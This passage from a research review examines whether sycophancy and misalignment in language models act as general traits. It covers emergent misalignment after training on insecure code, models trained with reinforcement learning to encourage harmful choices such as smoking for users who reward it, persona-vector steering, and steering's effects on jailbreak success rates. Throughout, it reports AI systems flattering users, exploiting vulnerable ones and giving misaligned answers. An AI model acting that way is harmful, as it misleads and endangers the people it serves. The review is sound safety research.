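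Overlap between training and test is harder to rule out. The health-only experiment excludes overlap in subject matter, and so does its counterpart, in which a model trained without health or science conversations improved on health evaluations. Neither excludes overlap in behaviour, since rewarding truthfulness should improve a test of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis. Truthfulness that carries over from medicine to coding does behave like a trait. But the main experiment rewarded fifteen traits at once, so it can't show that rewarding any one of them improved the others. Researchers would have to reward truthfulness alone and measure a different trait, such as fairness, to show that.

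General carefulness is a more serious alternative explanation. The beneficially trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. The researchers therefore looked at requests that both models answered. On these, the beneficially trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 11 points across all 20. The average gain was 20 points on the seven evaluations that directly test the trained traits, but 6 points on the other 13. Scores for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning hardly changed on the requests both models answered, so extra refusals may explain much of the apparent progress in those two areas.

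The trained model also improved by 4.7 points on difficult science questions and 7.1 points on software tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues report this as evidence that the training did not damage the model's capabilities. The gains could also mean that the model became more thorough at everything, which would raise many alignment scores without any change in its values.

Language models used as graders may also share a bias towards certain kinds of answer. The 53 evaluations use various formats and graders, and some of the health evaluations use criteria written by doctors, so one grader's bias is unlikely to explain the results. A bias common to several graders remains possible. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real use, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Those evaluations mainly address the separate possibility that the model had learned to recognize tests.

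Grading style is less of a problem for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to misaligned options in multiple-choice questions, which requires no grader. This probability rose after training on insecure code.

### Models in which misalignment did not spread

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general emergent misalignment is. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, in most cases twice with different random seeds, and had them complete 240 sentences covering eight categories such as deception, power-seeking and violence. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of .67), but the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models.

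Misalignment and untruthfulness often appeared separately. Of 23 training runs, seven produced misaligned completions, 13 lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and five did both. If the two effects were independent, about four runs (7 × 13/23) would be expected to show both. There is therefore little evidence that the same change produced both failures in these models.

The timing also fits poorly with the persona explanation. If a model learned to write insecure code by adopting a malicious character, the character should appear while the model is learning the task. Yet the models had acquired 93% of the skill, on average, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect misalignment, and the two conclude that stopping training early usually prevents it. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because learning the task and becoming misaligned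 were not clearly separate in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as safe when it does not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the version trained on secure code, so a small effect may remain.

Reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned early in training, and the researchers could not prevent this by stopping sooner without losing more than 10% of the skill. Dangerous medical advice is much closer than code to the tested questions about harm and safety. The spread may therefore depend on how similar the behaviours are, which a single trait of general badness would not explain.

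### Predicting which models will go wrong

A trait should also help predict how a model will respond to later training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with reinforcement learning to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users rewarded harmful responses that pleased them. One user, an aspiring fashion model, wanted to take up smoking to stay thin, and the language model learned to encourage it. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the users who rewarded harmful responses than the other users.

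There were three settings: a therapy chatbot whose instructions described the user as easily influenced, a general chatbot that had to infer from a user's style that they wanted approval, and political discussion. The table gives the rank correlations between benchmark scores from before training and harmful exploitation. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful safety benchmark would correlate negatively with exploitation.

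| Score before training | Therapy | General advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +.31 | −.87 | −.57 |
| Discrimination | −.64 | +.57 | +.65 |
| Five other safety benchmarks | −.11 to +.44 | −.11 to +.07 | −.28 to +.27 |
| General capability | −.63 | +.90 | +.76 |

Most safety benchmarks had no predictive value. The sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model adopts the user's stated opinion, was a strong predictor only for general advice. The correlation for politics was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In both settings, the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. Sycophancy scores were not predictive in therapy, where the instructions explicitly described the user's vulnerability.

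Even the success in general advice is not clear evidence of a trait. Capability predicted exploitation slightly better than sycophancy did, and 11 models are too few to separate the two reliably. More capable models may have been better at detecting who wanted approval. The benchmark would have to predict exploitation among equally capable models to meet the sixth criterion.

### Whether the trait existed before training

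Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the models' behaviour before training did not predict which would become harmful. Three of the Qwen models treated the two kinds of user alike at first, then diverged considerably. Training may easily produce a tendency even when a model's earlier behaviour shows no sign of it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a readiness inside Qwen2.5 14B. He had the model process identical replies twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. Even before any misaligned training, these differences had much in common across four unrelated fields. When he removed the shared directions from the activations throughout training on bad data, 0% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing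 random directions had no effect, and adding the shared ones to the model without the bad training made it misaligned.

This is the best evidence that training draws on links that already exist. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which may be why it prevented misalignment. Nadaf's insecure-code models also didn't reproduce the original contrast. They gave misaligned replies 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

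Nadaf's model had already been trained as an assistant, which might have created the links. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model too, so assistant training is not necessary for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that varying the text about AI in the earliest stage of training changed how often four models misbehaved by default, but that all four became misaligned after narrow training.

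The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, so training on sabotaged code created the tendency to give them, though it may have done so through links between behaviours that already existed. Those links may not explain how released models differ. Few developers train a model on sabotaged code, and models without that training may vary in honesty, sycophancy and caution for unrelated reasons. So scores on alignment evaluations can correlate only weakly across OpenAI's models, even though a small amount of training improved most of those scores at once.

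## Steering a model along a trait direction

A developer can make a chatbot less sycophantic by training it further, but that takes new data and may change many other behaviours. Adding or subtracting a steering vector while the model writes takes less work and is easy to undo. A single control for sycophancy would save the developer from having to find and fix flattery, abandoned sums and one-sided verdicts separately, but only if these faults depend on something they share inside the model.

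### How to make a persona vector

Researchers now often use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method:

1. Describe the trait in ordinary language, for example as agreeing with users whether or not they are right, and write a rubric for scoring replies on it.
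2. Write instructions that ask the model to show the trait and others that ask it to do the opposite. Collect replies to the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
3. Have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Discard replies that don't show the intended behaviour or don't make sense.
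4. At one layer, average the activations over the words of each remaining reply, then take the difference between the two groups' averages, as for other steering vectors. The result is the persona vector, v.

To monitor a model, a developer calculates how far its activation h extends along the vector:

z = (v · h) / |v|

A rising z suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. To steer the model as it writes, the developer adds or subtracts the vector. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector while training the model on data that would teach it the trait, then removes the vector after training. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait during training, the model's parameters should need to change less in that direction.

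The description and the rubric determine what counts as the trait. If they mention only agreement, a vector can pass every check without reducing flattery. When the same rubric scores the steered replies, a large drop in score shows only that the vector controls whatever the rubric describes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that several ways of eliciting a persona all produced effective vectors, but that each brought out different facets of the persona.

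They also found that usable persona vectors appeared in OLMo 3 7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and that vectors from the base model still steered the finished assistant. Assistant training therefore did not create these directions.

### Which traits respond to steering

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models and added each vector at increasing strengths. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. If the unsteered score was below 70, they called the trait steerable when steering added at least 10 points and intractable when it hardly raised the score. They also called a trait intractable if the method produced no usable vector for it.

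| Kind of trait | Qwen3 8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss 20B: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist's manner (17 traits) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

One general trait is missing for gpt-oss because the model would not generate examples of it. The natural traits were mostly ones people would want in an assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models, but none of the undesirable ones were. Sycophancy was steerable in both models, and in gpt-oss it was among the five traits that rose most, along with exaggeration and excessive validation.

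The natural traits barely moved, partly because they had little room to rise. The audit only added vectors, so it does not show that subtracting the sycophancy vector would make either model less sycophantic.

Zeng and colleagues then added two vectors at once, each at full strength, for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3 8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points from their levels when steered alone. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits, but only three of the 19 traits were natural, so the contrast with natural traits depends on those three. Two vectors at full strength also usually push the activations further than one does, so some pairs may have collapsed because the push was too strong, even if the traits do not conflict. A developer who wants to correct two faults should test both vectors together,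 starting at lower strengths.

### From one form of sycophancy to another

If a vector captures a broad trait, it should also reduce forms of the failure that its examples left out. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector made from examples of giving in on facts also reduced giving in on opinions, and vice versa, but this was much less true in Llama 3.1 8B. Baez and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing sycophancy in Llama. With one vector made from both kinds of example, the lowest rates they could reach without too many unclear replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With a separate vector for each, the rates were 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely because two adjustable strengths offer more settings to choose from, but halving the rate for opinions is a substantial gain.

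Jain and colleagues found that flattery from the user and pressure to agree with a group shifted Gemma 2 9B's activations along different directions, so a vector made from one kind of pressure may work less well against the other. Some models may have no usable vector. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in to pushback.

Making a model less sycophantic doesn't necessarily make its advice better. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model challenged users in 16% of the cases that warranted it. Subtracting a sycophancy persona vector raised that rate to only 20%. A vector made from examples of constructive challenge raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%. For a developer who wants a particular good behaviour, examples of that behaviour are a better starting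 point than subtracting a broad fault.

Subtracting a sycophancy vector can also make a model contrary. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a steered model that did not simply affirm an elementary mathematical truth and instead gave a confused answer about being unable to disagree. Testing a model only on false claims would not reveal this problem, because the model may already reject nearly all of them.

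Buchan's steering also reduced agreement with true claims. He found a way to predict which topics steering will affect most. For each topic, he measured how often the model agreed with each of two opposite claims and took the lower rate. A model that agrees 90% of the time that cats are better than dogs, and 80% of the time that dogs are better, would score 80%. These scores correlated .88 with the effect of steering across 25 topics. Predictions for 12 new topics correlated .84 with the actual effects. The test takes little compute, and a developer could use it to find topics on which the model agrees with whatever the user says, then check whether steering is worthwhile there.

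Vectors made for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate with a vector made from examples of sycophancy about politics and language research. The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B, though they were almost perpendicular to that vector.

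The result for Qwen is less impressive than it looks because random vectors of the same strength also reduced its sycophancy, by a third to nearly half as much as the role vectors did. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect. Since several unrelated directions can lower the same score, a lower score is not evidence that a vector has captured the trait.

These results support using a broad vector only in models where a vector made from one form of sycophancy reduces the others without affecting correct agreement. Otherwise, each form needs its own vector, as with sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in Llama.

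### How much of the behaviour a vector explains

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether steering uses the same computation that normally produces a behaviour. For refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B, they traced which connections between the model's components lead to a vector and which carry its effect to the output.

In one experiment, researchers ran the model on the same questions twice, first with an instruction to be sycophantic and then with an instruction not to be, and copied all or part of the activations from the second run into the first. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the sycophancy vector points along the first. If the activation is (3, 1) in the sycophantic run and (1, 4) in the other, copying only the part along the vector gives (1, 1), and copying only the rest gives (3, 4). In the real model, copying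 the part along the vector removed 30% of the difference between the two runs in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Copying everything else removed 49%, and copying the whole activation removed 81%.

Refusal depended much more on a single direction than sycophancy did. Disabling the connections that build up the refusal signal made the model far less inclined to refuse, and restoring only the part of the activation along the refusal vector reversed 94% of that drop. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the sycophancy vector captures only part of what the instruction changes.

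Steering nevertheless worked well for sycophancy, and it required few connections. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the model's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score still fell to 39.4 when the researchers let the effect pass through only 4% of the later connections. But they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reproduce most of the sycophancy that the instruction itself caused. With only 9,776 connections, the score was 27.4, compared with 82.0 in the intact model.

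A vector can work well for changing sycophancy but poorly for detecting it, because the rest of the activation also contributes. A low reading along the vector therefore does not rule out sycophancy. Subtracting a vector taken from the end of the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. Subtracting one taken from the replies closed 21.0%, and subtracting both closed 74.9%. These results come from one model that the researchers had told to be sycophantic, and sycophancy may arise differently without such an instruction.

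### Behaviours that change along with the target

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They scored 67 behaviours in three open models while steering each one they could reliably control. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. Most were modest, and the median significant effect changed a score by .20 to .25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about .007 for random vectors.

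Side effects often ran in only one direction, or had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. One shared tendency would not easily explain such a pair, because raising either behaviour should then raise the other. The usual check, the cosine between two vectors, cannot show these reversals because it is the same in both directions. Even the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

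One pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. In unsteered replies, the main pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation in the same behaviours. Steering can therefore make behaviours change together even when they are hardly related in ordinary use. This weakens the evidence from steering for the fifth criterion, that changing one expression of a trait changes the others. A researcher who finds that a vector reduces both flattery and false agreement should check whether it has simply made the replies shorter.

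Ong and colleagues could partly predict the side effects from unsteered text. They trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map W that predicts activations at that layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Knowing which behaviours usually change under steering was a better guide than the method to which would change most. Developers can therefore keep a standard list of sensitive behaviours and retest them whenever they steer a model. The scores should be read with some caution, because human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

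In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer refusal, hallucination and bias in three models, then tested other behaviours. Reasoning hardly changed, but social behaviours, including sycophancy, were among the most affected. Removing a model's tendency to refuse often made it more sycophantic. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases usually reduced side effects, so it is a sensible choice for a fault that appears in one kind of situation. It worked poorly for bias, because the target prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

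### Preventative steering and refusal

Refusal of harmful requests needs its own tests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering. Without steering, the training raised the trait scores to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores after training with the strongest steering, and how that steering changed the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

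| Training data and model | Trait score with steering (%) | Successful attacks, without → with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

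Steering against hallucination changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. Training on the hallucination data had apparently made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the steering may mainly have prevented that.

Llama trained on sycophancy data is the exception. Steering reduced sycophancy more in this model than in either Qwen model, but its rate of successful attacks on HarmBench rose by 3.7 percentage points. On XSTest, another safety benchmark, its compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59% while the HarmBench rate stayed the same. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes in Llama may be noise, but the disagreement between benchmarks is a good reason to use more than one.

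The usual checks would have missed these changes. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and scores on a general knowledge test varied by no more than 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. Developers should also test whether the model still answers harmless requests.

Subtracting the vector from the original models at run time brought trait scores below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that it fell to 40% when the researchers steered Llama against hallucination. They did not measure refusal under run-time steering, so the study can't show which method is safer.

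### Warmth, excitement and agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth increased errors and agreement with false beliefs, which suggests that a friendly manner and sycophancy are linked. Characters played by language models show a similar link. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play and asked them to agree with users' opinions. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often, with correlations of up to .87, but in gpt-oss 20B the correlation was −.48.

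However, playing a character usually made a model less sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant but 5% of the time on average across the characters. All but a few of the characters, including most of the agreeable ones, agreed less often than the assistant. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about the assistant's sycophancy.

Steering gives only limited support for the link between warmth and sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase agreement in Gemma. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), changing an emotion's level of excitement affected sycophancy more consistently than changing its pleasantness, but it moved the sycophancy rate on philosophical questions only between 65% and 71%. These results give developers little reason to expect that making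 a model colder will make it more honest. Developers who steer against sycophancy directly should check whether the model's replies have become harsher.

### Whether suppressed sycophancy returns in another form

Some users suspect that suppressing one form of sycophancy makes another appear. Coetzee, an engineer who used Claude models daily for months, argues this in a post that the LessWrong forum automatically rejected. He banned a list of flattering and hedging phrases and used a program to block replies that contained them. He then noticed the model deferring to him in other ways, such as softening its claims. After he added instructions against that, he caught it building an analysis on one of his mistaken premises.

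The evidence is very weak. It consists of seven incidents that one user noticed. In one, the model just used a banned phrase, and in another it checked the user's claims too much, which is hardly deference. The user had no comparison without the ban, so the other faults may have been there all along and become noticeable only when the flattery stopped.

If different forms of sycophancy have a common cause, that alone would not make the others increase when one is blocked. The underlying tendency would be unchanged, so the other forms should stay the same. Substitution would occur only if the forms competed, for example if a model that could no longer praise an essay became more likely to accept its argument. Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer false agreement with little effect on praise, which does not suggest such competition, though banning phrases might work differently from steering.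 The closest controlled result concerns bias. When Siu and colleagues reduced stereotyped answers in Qwen2.5 7B, the model could become worse at rejecting openly toxic statements. That might be substitution or an ordinary side effect.

Coetzee proposes a test that compares a model without restrictions, one with only the flattering phrases banned, and others with broader instructions. If his account is right, banning the phrases should make the model abandon more correct answers and accept more false premises than it does without restrictions. Until someone runs that test, a developer who bans flattering phrases can measure how often the model does each before and after the ban.
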